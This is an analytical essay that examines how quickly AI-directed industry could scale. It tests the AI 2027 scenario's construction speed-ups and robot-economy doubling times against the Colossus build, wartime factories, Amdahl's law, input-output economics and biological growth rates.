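The scenario's real example of very fast building is one of the world's largest data centres, which Elon Musk built in about a tenth of the usual time, according to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Musk's company xAI brought the data centre, called Colossus, online in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024 with 100,000 NVIDIA chips. The AI Futures Project imagines AIs that are as much better than Musk as he is than an ordinary construction manager. But it takes Huang's remark "with a massive grain of salt", and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

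Huang's account of how fast xAI built its supercomputer should be treated with caution, because it differs from his own company's. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* quotes him as saying that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and, after delivery, another year to get working. Huang claimed that xAI took 19 days from deciding to go ahead to starting to train an AI. NVIDIA (2024) counts the 19 days from when the first rack of computers rolled onto the floor. The facility and the computer together took 122 days, a figure that Fortune (2024) also quotes from Musk.

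How impressive this is depends on the baseline. Musk had been told that a data centre would take 18 to 24 months, according to Sizzltek's *Colossus (supercomputer)*. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) compared progress at xAI's next site with that of a rival project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The speed-ups below are calculated from these figures.

| What xAI did | xAI's time | Time for comparison | Speed-up |
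|---|---|---|---|
| Got the delivered computers working | 19 days | 1 year (Huang) | 19 |
| Built the whole of Colossus | 122 days | 4 years (Huang, with planning) | 12 |
| Built the whole of Colossus | 122 days | 18–24 months (the estimate Musk was given) | 4.5–6 |
| Prepared the first 200 megawatts of Colossus 2 | 6 months | 15 months (Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI) | 2.5 |

The "tenth of the usual time" in AI 2027 is closest to the second row. The last row is the best guide to the wartime comparison, because xAI's rivals, like the arms makers of 1942, were also rich and in a hurry. But Ontiveros and colleagues measured the six months by counting the chillers on the site, so the figure is the time taken to get a building ready for computers, rather than to get a system working.

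Some of the speed did come from management. According to Moneywise, Huang praised Musk for being "present at the point of action" and for not accepting "I'm waiting for them" as an excuse. An AI on every worker's phone could be present everywhere work is happening at once, so this part of the example supports the scenario.

Much of the rest came from avoiding delays that good management couldn't have shortened. Musk bought an empty Electrolux appliance factory instead of constructing a new building. For electricity, xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. It later applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025 and received it in July, according to a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, Pallone (2026). The permit alone took longer than building Colossus had. According to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being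 Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the first phase of the site got its full grid supply only on 1 May 2025, eight months after the computers started up, and about half the turbines were to stay on to power the second phase.

AI 2027's special economic zones would also waive permits, so these shortcuts don't disqualify the example. At Colossus 2, where the grid again couldn't deliver in time, the turbine count rose from 27 to 57 in under seven weeks in the spring of 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the missing permits. Pallone reports that the Justice Department then intervened on the company's side, arguing that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security. In at least this one case, a government tried to remove a legal obstacle to AI infrastructure, as the scenario expects.

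But shortcuts like these work best for one company at a time. The turbines came largely from Solaris, a rental firm with a fleet of about 600 megawatts, and in 2025 xAI was already using roughly 400 of them. A second customer of the same size would have had to wait for someone to build more turbines. If OpenBrain and its Chinese rival both tried to equip hundreds of robot factories at once, they would soon use up the idle machinery.

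A robot factory is also harder to build than a data centre. Colossus consists of many identical racks, and other companies had already made the chips and servers inside them. The 122 days show how quickly a determined company can fit out an existing building when the equipment is available. A robot factory needs presses, moulds and test rigs made for its particular product, and somebody has to design and build these before they can be installed.

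Using Colossus to justify a speed-up over the war also counts some advantages twice. The wartime factories had government money, official backing and, from 1942, first call on scarce materials, so the wartime figure of 18 months already includes whatever Colossus gained from money, priority and lenient officials. Only the gain from better management should be added, and on the table's most relevant comparison that gain is less than a factor of 2.5.

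### Alexander's argument from Willow Run

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a post of personal opinions about the scenario, Alexander bases his case for fast construction on Ford's Willow Run plant, which could produce a bomber an hour about three years after the government's request. He attributes this speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He then asks whether a superintelligence would have the same advantages.

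He thinks money would be easy to raise, because anyone offered a share in a superintelligence would invest. He expects government support because of competition with China. If full automation meant growth of 50% a year and a half-hearted version meant 25%, a delay of more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". The AIs would also be very good at persuasion. AI companies could buy existing factories. In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla put together, so it could have bought Ford. He writes that talent is obviously no issue.

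Alexander reports the scenario's view that if the bureaucrats of the 1940s could do it in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. He is sceptical, but he can offer only "vague heuristics" as objections and thinks the other forecasters have researched the question carefully.

He is right to be sceptical of this step. Ford also had money, support and factories, so those are reasons to expect another Willow Run, which would take about three years. Talent is the only item on the list that could make the next one faster, so it would have to account for the whole threefold improvement. It could account for some of it, because design changes delayed Willow Run for months and a superintelligence might settle on a good design before ordering tools. But Ford also lost time because workers had nowhere to live, and a better manager would still have had to build houses for them.

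### The time that nobody can shorten

A simple formula gives the limit on what better management can achieve. Let a job take one unit of time, and let s be the share of it that no manager can shorten. If the AIs do everything else k times faster, the job takes s + (1 − s)/k, so

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 20% of the time can't be shortened, no amount of intelligence will make the job more than five times faster.

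| Share that can't be shortened (s) | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 33% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A fivefold speed-up therefore requires the fixed share to be well below a fifth. For an 18-month ramp, the unavoidable waiting would have to total much less than three and a half months. Alexander's threefold speed-up is easier to believe because it allows up to six months of waiting.

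In the Colossus project, for example, installing the computers took 19 of the 122 days. If xAI had done that part instantly and nothing else had changed, the project would still have lasted 103 days, a speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

Nobody has measured s for a factory conversion, but the largest contributor is probably the delivery of machine tools, as it was in the war. Much of a long delivery time is often spent waiting in a queue. An important customer can jump the queue, but the other customers then wait longer, and if they are also building robot factories, the total delay doesn't fall. To shorten the queue, the AIs would have to speed up the toolmakers, who need machine tools of their own.

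Concrete curing is a smaller problem. Engineers usually specify the strength of concrete at 28 days, but faster mixes exist and a converted plant needs less concrete. Heavy equipment from Asia spends weeks at sea, and a large press is hard to send by air. Testing can be hard to speed up, because a joint that has to run for 1,000 hours before anyone trusts it will take about six weeks however clever its designer is. Permits can take longer than any of these, but a government can abolish the requirement for them very quickly.

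Waiting only slows a project when it holds up everything else. In a slow project, the concrete can harden while managers are still arguing with suppliers, without delaying the project. Once AIs can settle those arguments in an afternoon, everyone has to wait for the concrete. The 28 days it takes to harden are 5% of an 18-month ramp but almost a quarter of a four-month one. An estimate of s based on the delays people complained about in 1942 will therefore probably be too low.

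The formula also treats everything that isn't fixed as equally easy to speed up, and physical work isn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a conversion is 40% planning and coordination, 40% manual work and 20% waiting. AIs do the planning 100 times faster, and their instructions make the workers twice as fast. The job then takes

0.40/100 + 0.40/2 + 0.20 ≈ 0.40

of the original time, so it goes two and a half times faster. To reach five with the same gains, planning and coordination would have to account for about 70% of the original time, with manual work at 20% and waiting at 10%. Hiring more workers would help, up to the point where they get in each other's way.

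### The same dispute about AI research

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, and critics of AI 2027 have mostly used it against the scenario's forecast of AI research. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, for example, doesn't discuss factories. The scenario's supporting research estimates that people working without AI help or extra computing power would need about 95 years for the final step to superintelligence, and that AIs working at least 250 times faster would cut this to under five months. Newman objected that this speed-up requires almost every detail of the work to go faster. If AI research consists of 200 activities, and AIs are little help with ten that make up 1% of the work, progress can't be more than 100 times faster.

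A commenter, Ryan, replied that the scenario rules this out by definition. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is at least as good as the best person at any task that would otherwise cause a delay. It also runs 30 times faster, so even a task at which it only matches a human takes a thirtieth of the time. Ryan argued that the real limit is computing power for experiments, and that better judgement about which experiments to run can get much more out of it. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

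That reply works well for research, where the AI does the work itself. It doesn't apply to the start of a robot build-up, because an AI that thinks 40 times faster than a person can't make a fitter's hands move 40 times faster. The point about judgement applies better. A good engineer might design a robot with half as many machined parts and so need half as many machine tools, just as a good researcher gets more from each experiment.

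Another commenter made a related point by comparing human engineering with evolution. Evolution takes millions of years, so an observer who knew only evolution might have doubted that people could build an aeroplane in a thousand. People managed it by never considering methods that slow. A superintelligence might likewise reject any factory design that involved a six-month wait. xAI did something similar when it rented turbines instead of waiting for the grid. The share of time that can't be shortened thus depends partly on the plan, which is the best argument for a high multiplier. But a planner can reduce that share only as far as slow steps have quicker substitutes, and it is far from obvious that they do for precision machinery.

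### Ten times the output from human workers

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion gives a larger estimate, based on what workers could produce rather than on schedules. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour, the stage before robots take over, could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. The AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories. None of this requires better robots, so it could in principle spread quickly, though Davidson and Hadshar expect regulation and people's ability to adapt to affect the pace.

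| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | US labourers earn $13–26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | None; office workers would switch to manual jobs |

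Multiplied together, these make 12, which they round to ten.

The figure for individual workers has the best support, though it assumes that advice can turn an average worker into one of the best. Some of the difference between average and top workers must come from strength, dexterity and experience. On an assembly line, how fast one person could work hardly matters, because everyone has to keep pace with the line.

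The threefold gain from better organization is more doubtful. A top firm may be more productive because it has newer machines or can charge higher prices, and an AI can't give other firms those advantages by advising them. The best firms presumably also employ many of the best workers. If so, multiplying the first two gains counts part of the same advantage twice.

The extra manual workers are the weakest part of the estimate. Forethought says only that moving office workers into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X". To double the manual workforce, at least one office worker would have to switch for every current manual worker, and do the job equally well. The wartime aircraft industry recruited people much faster than that, but it was one industry, and the government was building plants for it. If twice as many people share the same machines, and capital's share of income is between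 a quarter and a third, output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7.

Leaving out the new workers reduces the total to six, and using the lower figure for individual productivity reduces it to 4.5. Even that would be an extraordinary gain, and it would require several times as much steel, electricity and parts, so miners, power companies and parts makers would have to improve about as much as everyone else.

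OpenBrain's converted car plants would need a tenfold gain to go from 100,000 robots a month to a million without new buildings. Most of that increase would have to come from new equipment, because a production line has a maximum speed and a plant that already runs two shifts can add only one more.

A toolmaker can also increase its output without delivering the first machine any sooner. If its staff become ten times as productive, it might finish ten presses in the six months it used to need for one. A robot factory waiting for its first press would still wait six months, unless the toolmaker could put all the extra effort into that one machine. AI 2027's four-month ramp depends on the first press arriving sooner.

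## Doubling times estimated from costs, factory output and industry statistics

Better management affects how soon the first robot factories open. After that, growth depends on how long factories, mines and power plants take to build a second set of themselves. AI 2027 puts this doubling time at about a year, and several other forecasts that assume full automation give similar figures. Forecasters have based their estimates on the weight of a car factory, the time a robot takes to earn back its price, the value of factories relative to the value of their output, and data on what each American industry buys from the others.

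### The weight of a car factory

A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, according to AI 2027, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about as quickly. The example is Tesla's plant in Shanghai. The AI Futures Project multiplies 750,000 cars a year by about two tons each and gets 1.5 million tons. It estimates the weight of the plant from the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. The plant has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh

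365,000 × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons

A skyscraper needs stronger supports than a low building, so the plant is probably lighter than that. The project claims only that the plant weighs well under a million tons. At a million tons, it would make its own weight in cars in eight months, and at 593,000 tons, in less than five. The output figure is also conservative, since EVWire puts the plant's 2025 production higher, at about 851,000 cars.

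The calculation leaves out the plant's suppliers. The Lingang government, which runs the part of Shanghai where the plant stands, reports that over 95% of the plant's components are local, so the plant relies on a large network of other Chinese factories. Those factories in turn depend on steel mills, smelters and mines, and a robot economy would have to reproduce all of these. If the Tesla plant made up a fifth of the whole supply chain by weight, the chain would weigh nearly three million tons and take two years to make its own weight in cars.

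The comparison also uses cars, but expanding production requires equipment such as door presses and aluminium smelters. Most of a factory's weight is concrete and structural steel, which cost much less per ton than cars, but its presses and machine tools are harder to make, so it is unclear whether using cars makes the estimated doubling time too short or too long. The comparison is decent evidence against a doubling time of several decades, but it is too imprecise to distinguish one year from three.

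### How soon a robot earns back its price

In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, used wages to estimate how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce an equivalent set. For computers, he compared the price of a chip, tens of thousands of dollars, with the wages of skilled people, who often earn $100 an hour. A $30,000 chip that did such a person's work would earn its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work. For a robot, he assumed a price of $50,000. An excellent factory worker who never stopped might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so a robot that did the same work would pay for itself in months (three months at $200,000 a year).

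Shulman also made an estimate by weight. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and he estimated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. If a car weighs 1.5 tons, that allows 90 kg per robot. He conceded that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but the industry's revenue of about $2 trillion comes to only $22 per kilogram of car, while a 90 kg robot at $50,000 costs over $550 per kilogram. Robots would have to become many times cheaper before the car industry's present resources could produce a billion of them a year.

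Binder gives a more recent version, with a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour:

$30 × 8,760 hours = $262,800 a year

$30,000 / $262,800 ≈ 0.11 years, or about six weeks

The price is a forecast that assumes robots are produced on the scale of the car industry. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one, but neither robot can yet do a factory worker's job.

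Six weeks is a payback time, the time a machine takes to earn back its purchase price. If robots could do this, investors would rush to buy them. But the number of robots wouldn't double every six weeks, partly because labour is worth $30 an hour only while workers are scarce. As robots multiplied, the price of labour would fall towards the cost of running a robot. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series of posts behind the essay, robots and computers eventually replace a worker at roughly 8% of the present wage. At 8% of $30, or $2.40 an hour, the robot would earn $21,000 a year and need 17 months to pay for itself, even if its computing were free.

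A robot also needs tools and workspace, so a second robot adds little in a workshop with one lathe. The appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts about $34 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure used in American production, or over $200,000 per worker. If each robot needed $200,000 of such capital, the robot and its capital would together cost $230,000 and take ten and a half months to earn back at today's wages. This other capital accounts for most of the difference between Binder's six weeks and the usual estimate of a year.

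### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought tried both kinds of reasoning in an appendix to its note on the industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar assumed today's physical technology, combined with plentiful AI to control the machines. Their preferred method compares the value of factories with the value they add each year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions and turns the fraction upside down, but its answer is right.) At that pace, they would take

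5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much as their own capital is worth.

Value added excludes what a factory buys from others, so this method accounts for suppliers better than weighing does. The two-year estimate holds for the whole supply chain if mines and power plants produce as much value per dollar of equipment as factories do. They generally produce less, which lengthens the doubling time. But new machines can start work before the full set is finished, which shortens it. With immediate reinvestment and no wear, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and double in a little over 17 months.

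Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of making equipment is human labour, which robots would have to replace. Davidson and Hadshar think the gains from running factories day and night would outweigh this labour cost. They also expect AI control to make capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to between six months and a year.

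Davidson and Hadshar's estimate depends mostly on that last step, which Binder's evidence suggests is too optimistic. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between the best and worst plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management and research. A third of that 50% gain would raise every plant's output by about a sixth, which would shorten a two-year doubling time to about 21 months. AI might run factories better than any human manager does, but it would have to be much better to reach Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of one year.

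Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts from a robot's payback time. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population has to double in a year, each factory has to earn back its cost in one year, and the charge is ten times as high. Building factories in weeks would raise costs further. These added costs become small at a doubling time of around two years, so they settle on one to two years, then halve it on the assumption that human thinking accounts for half the cost of a robot.

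They rightly put less weight on this method, since the final halving depends on a condition that may not be met. The main text puts the first doublings "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years" for the real world. According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. That is a useful precedent for a single product, but all three industries could draw on a much larger economy for materials and machines.

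Forethought expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

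3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

This has the same shape as the time-horizon curve that titotal criticized, and it can't continue for long. But it shows that a constant one-year doubling time is only a starting point in these forecasts.

The estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method of comparing factories with their output. The AI Futures Project writes that it basically agrees with an earlier Forethought analysis, and Binder lists Forethought's note among the estimates that agree with his. A mistake shared by this small group, such as underestimating how hard it is to build specialized machinery, could affect all of their figures.

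### The fastest an economy can grow

Input-output tables are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. They make it possible to include the suppliers instead of guessing at them. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the maximum rate at which an economy described in this way can expand:

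x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A contains what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of output, such as the steel in a machine. B contains the equipment each industry must own for every dollar of yearly output. The growth rate is g. The equation divides everything the economy makes between the materials industries use up (Ax) and additions to their equipment (gBx). In this simple form, nothing wears out and people consume nothing.

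Take an economy with two industries, steel and machines. Making $1 of machines uses up 50 cents of steel. A steelworks needs $2 of machines for each dollar of steel it makes in a year, and a machine factory needs $1 of machines for each dollar of machines. Suppose the economy makes $1 of steel and $2 of machines a year. All the steel goes into the machines. The two industries together own $2 + $2 = $4 of machines, and they make $2 of new ones each year, so

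g = 2 / 4 = 0.5

and the economy doubles every ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

Wear and consumption both slow growth in the same economy. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, replacing them uses 40 cents of the $2, so g falls to 0.4 and doubling takes 1.7 years. If nothing wears out but people take half of the new machines for their own use, g is 0.25 and doubling takes 2.8 years.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If a new machine starts work T years after it leaves the factory, the growth rate has to satisfy

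g = 0.5 × e^(−gT)

With a one-year delay, the growth rate g is about 0.35 per year and the economy doubles every two years. If the machines became ten times as productive, g would rise to only about 1.33, and the economy would double in a little over six months. Without the delay, it would double in less than two months with these more productive machines. An AI that improved every machine would therefore speed up growth much less if it still had to wait a year for each one.

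### Results for American industry

Binder applies this method to the American tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. The calculation uses 398 of them and adds two, for robots and computing. Since no official table describes a mature robot industry, Binder assumes that robot makers would buy a mixture of what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy. In the model, every industry replaces its workers with robots and computing, and reinvests everything it makes.

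In his August 2026 essay, Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays "well under two years". If half of output goes to people, the doubling time is 20 months. If the economy stops burning fossil fuels, the doubling time is closer to two years than one.

The table below shows how the costs in *The AI Industrial Explosion* add up, with each row including the costs in the rows above it. The doubling times, in months, follow from the growth rates in the series.

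| What the model includes | Today's working hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one for equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can work at night and do maintenance faster than people. That gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, counting every cost except consumption.

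The 20-month figure for an economy that reinvests half its output appears to leave out the delays, since it is almost exactly twice the ten or 11 months near the top of the middle column. In the last row of that column, which includes the delays, people consume a little under half of output and the doubling time is 26 months. For an economy that people still run partly for their own benefit, a doubling time of about two years is therefore a better summary of Binder's work than one year.

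The essay also plays down the cost of automation, claiming that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not significantly affect the growth rate. In the series, the tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours, and from under 11 months to 18 months in factories that run day and night. Growth would still be extraordinary, but significantly slower.

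Computing is the more uncertain of the two costs. Binder relies on an estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second would match a human brain, though the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. On the central estimate, a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces 130 workers earning $70,000 each and pays for itself in about 17 days. If AIs needed a hundred times as much computing, paying it back would take almost five years. The price of running an AI of a given ability has been falling quickly, so a cost that high probably wouldn't last, but it could delay the start of rapid growth.

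The growth rate depends mainly on how much equipment each industry needs, but the official equipment figures cover only about 70 broad groups, not all 398 industries in the tables. Each industry is given its group's average, so the model can't show whether one kind of specialized machine takes unusually long to make. A reader of the series raised this problem for advanced chips, whose makers depend on very complex equipment with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to hold back growth, but allowed that he might be missing a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". A part that makes up a small share of total cost can still hold back growth if nothing else can replace it.

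Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 wealthy countries and got rates similar to the American one, after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems in their statistics. He couldn't find reliable data for China, which matters more to a forecast about robots than most of those countries do. He expects China would grow somewhat faster, because its industries use more labour and less equipment.

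### The years before the first doubling

All these doubling times describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, which the real economy does not have. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction makes up about a fifth of the fastest-growing economy, compared with under 5% of the American economy today. Machinery's share would have to rise sixteenfold, from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals' share elevenfold.

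The economy of steel and machines has the same difficulty if it starts badly balanced. Suppose $3 of its $4 of machines are in steelworks and only $1 is in machine factories. The machine factories can make only $1 of new machines a year, so growth begins at 25% instead of 50%, and two thirds of the steel capacity is not needed. Putting every new machine into the machine factories restores the balance after about 13 months.

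Binder models this transition with 71 broad industries and estimates that total production in the actual American economy would take several years to double. Machine and metal makers can expand quickly because they start small. Electricity grows more slowly because the country already produces a lot of it and new capacity takes a great deal of capital. Electricity production doubles in about four years, then again in another two. In a version of the model with half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with factories running day and night.

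In AI 2027, the early robot economy gets a large boost from equipment that it buys from people or strips for parts. That is plausible while the robot economy is small, but in Binder's model, dismantling existing buildings and machines adds little to total production and saves a few months at most. Most existing buildings and machines are either in use for things people need or, like houses, of little help in building factories.

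Robot numbers can multiply much sooner than electricity output. In Binder's model, robot production grows from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, and the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. In AI 2027's race ending, output reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If output doubled every year, it would add about 17 million robots in 2029 alone, so the scenario would reach 20 million in roughly half the time Binder's model takes. At $30,000 each, a million robots a month would cost $360 billion a year, a little over 1% of American output. An economy could therefore make that many robots while still years away from its first doubling, so reaching a million a month on time would be only weak evidence that the rest of the industrial explosion was on schedule.

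### Objections to the industry model

Binder argues that his estimate is too cautious because the tables describe production in 2017, when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. A company with no human staff doesn't need offices, drivers' cabs or a payroll department. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that removing these and building as fast as anyone has yet managed would reduce the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. There is little point in building a machine to last 30 years if the economy doubles every year, because the economy would grow a billionfold in that time.

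Old production methods might work even better once labour is nearly free. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton of steel. Binder found 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare across the decades, and his model could use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. With all such changes, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

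This reply is evidence against the claim that 2017 methods exaggerate growth, though the shortest doubling times depend on treating goods from different decades as equivalent. The range of doubling times includes the 7.6 months implied by AI 2027's acceleration of 1.5 orders of magnitude. But Binder doubts that existing or historical methods could go much faster, so the doubling every few weeks that AI 2027's story needs during 2029 would have to come from new technology. An engineer who read the series separately estimated that a machine shop with human staff could copy itself in about a year, or in about five weeks if robots ran it non-stop and everything in it were a fifth of its normal size.

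Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder responds with the one-in-twenty argument, in which workers released from other jobs do whatever machines can't. He says only the tasks involved in making machines matter for this kind of growth, so it doesn't matter whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. He expects somebody to have automated the last few tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. That is 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year there would be a little over four years to automate them. Four years is plausible for automating tasks such as fitting a cable or inspecting a weld, but less so for work that takes people years to learn.

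Companies usually take years to adopt even a good new technology. Binder thinks slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for his argument, which gives no date. But AI 2027 allows one year between superintelligence and mass production of robots, so a few years of slow adoption would make its schedule badly wrong even if Binder's growth rates were right.

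Insufficient demand looks like a weak objection to rapid growth for the first few years. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings, and people would probably want new things along the way. But many people would have lost their wages and might be unable to pay. Governments could tax the owners of the machines to support everyone else, but the input-output tables can't show whether they would.

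Binder also expects competition to overcome regulation and caution. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. He made the same case in July 2026 on Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. In a forum post of the same title about the episode, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but thinks the analysis does very little to show how likely it is.

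Grilo's criticism is fair. Binder assumes that robots can already do all the work and that owners reinvest most of what they earn, but he assigns no probability to either assumption. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* is similarly cautious about standard growth theory, which predicts that growth will accelerate once machines replace labour. It treats this prediction as strong evidence but warns that other bottlenecks may be affecting today's growth rates. While workers are scarce, a shortage of something else could easily go unnoticed.

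## Doubling times borrowed from living things

Estimates based on existing machinery give doubling times of several months at best. AI 2027's scenario requires much faster growth during 2029, and the argument that such growth is possible comes from biology. Organisms are physical systems that copy themselves from raw materials. If a population of flies can double in a day, the laws of physics allow doubling that fast, and a good enough engineer might build machines that do the same.

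### From insects to algae

The AI Futures Project follows its car-factory comparison with faster examples. Plants and insects often double in weeks, and bacteria reproduce in hours. The last example is an imaginary engineered alga, indigestible to ordinary sea life, that would double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Specially designed predators would turn the algae into more useful materials, which floating factories would use to make rockets and more floating factories. The project says only that this might happen eventually.

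Forethought uses organisms to estimate the top speed of its third stage, nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to serve as a model, because the machines have to be able to rebuild a whole industrial economy. They look instead at animals with brains. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 adults in eight days:

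8 days / log₂(202 / 2) = 8 / 6.66 ≈ 1.2 days per doubling

If nine eggs in ten died, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 2.3 days. Rats are a more cautious comparison, and their populations double in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks.

They admit that a brain alone isn't enough, because nobody can program a fly's brain. Their machines would need either a way to take instructions from AIs or instincts that switched them from copying themselves to building other things.

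### Covering the ocean in two months

At two doublings a day, 60 days gives 120 doublings, which multiply the starting amount by 2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Far fewer would be enough. An algal cell a hundredth of a millimetre across covers about 10⁻¹⁰ square metres, and the oceans cover about 3.6 × 10¹⁴. Starting from a single cell, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(3.6 × 10¹⁴ / 10⁻¹⁰) = log₂(3.6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 82

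and they take 41 days. Starting from a patch of one square metre, it takes 48 doublings, or 24 days.

The two months therefore include a margin of at least 38 doublings, or 19 days. The algae could double every 17 or 18 hours instead of every 12 and still finish within two months. The full 120 doublings would turn one cell into a mass of algae slightly heavier than Mars. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain the two-month figure, which is probably a round number with some allowance for setbacks.

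Algae released in one place might have to spread 20,000 kilometres in 60 days, or about 14 kilometres an hour, which is faster than ocean currents. Ships or drones could solve that by seeding many places at once. Feeding the algae would be harder, because much of the open ocean has little of the nitrogen, phosphorus and iron they need.

The 12-hour doubling time also applies only to the algae, while the output of rockets depends on how fast the floating factories can multiply. The two-industry economy of steel and machines, which doubled every 1.4 years, shows how little a fast-growing raw material can help. Even if steel there became free and unlimited, the machine factories would still need a dollar of machines for each dollar of machines they made in a year, so the doubling time would only halve, to a little over eight months.

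### What organisms don't have to make

Fruit flies and rats, like the Tesla factory in Shanghai, have the advantage of using supplies that others make. A fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already built, and its doubling time leaves out the months it took to grow the fruit. Plants and algae are a fairer comparison because they start from sunlight, water, air and minerals. Some single-celled algae still double within a day in good conditions, so this objection weakens the case for fast doubling but doesn't refute it.

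The difference in materials is more serious. Organisms consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which are common in air and water, and they assemble these elements at low temperatures. No organism makes computer chips or steel, which melts at around 1,500°C. Forethought treats the human body as evidence that capable robots could be made of abundant elements, and it may be right. But such robots would need an entirely different industry from the one carmakers could convert in 2028. If the robot economy keeps using steel and chips, a fly's doubling time is very weak evidence of how fast that economy could double.

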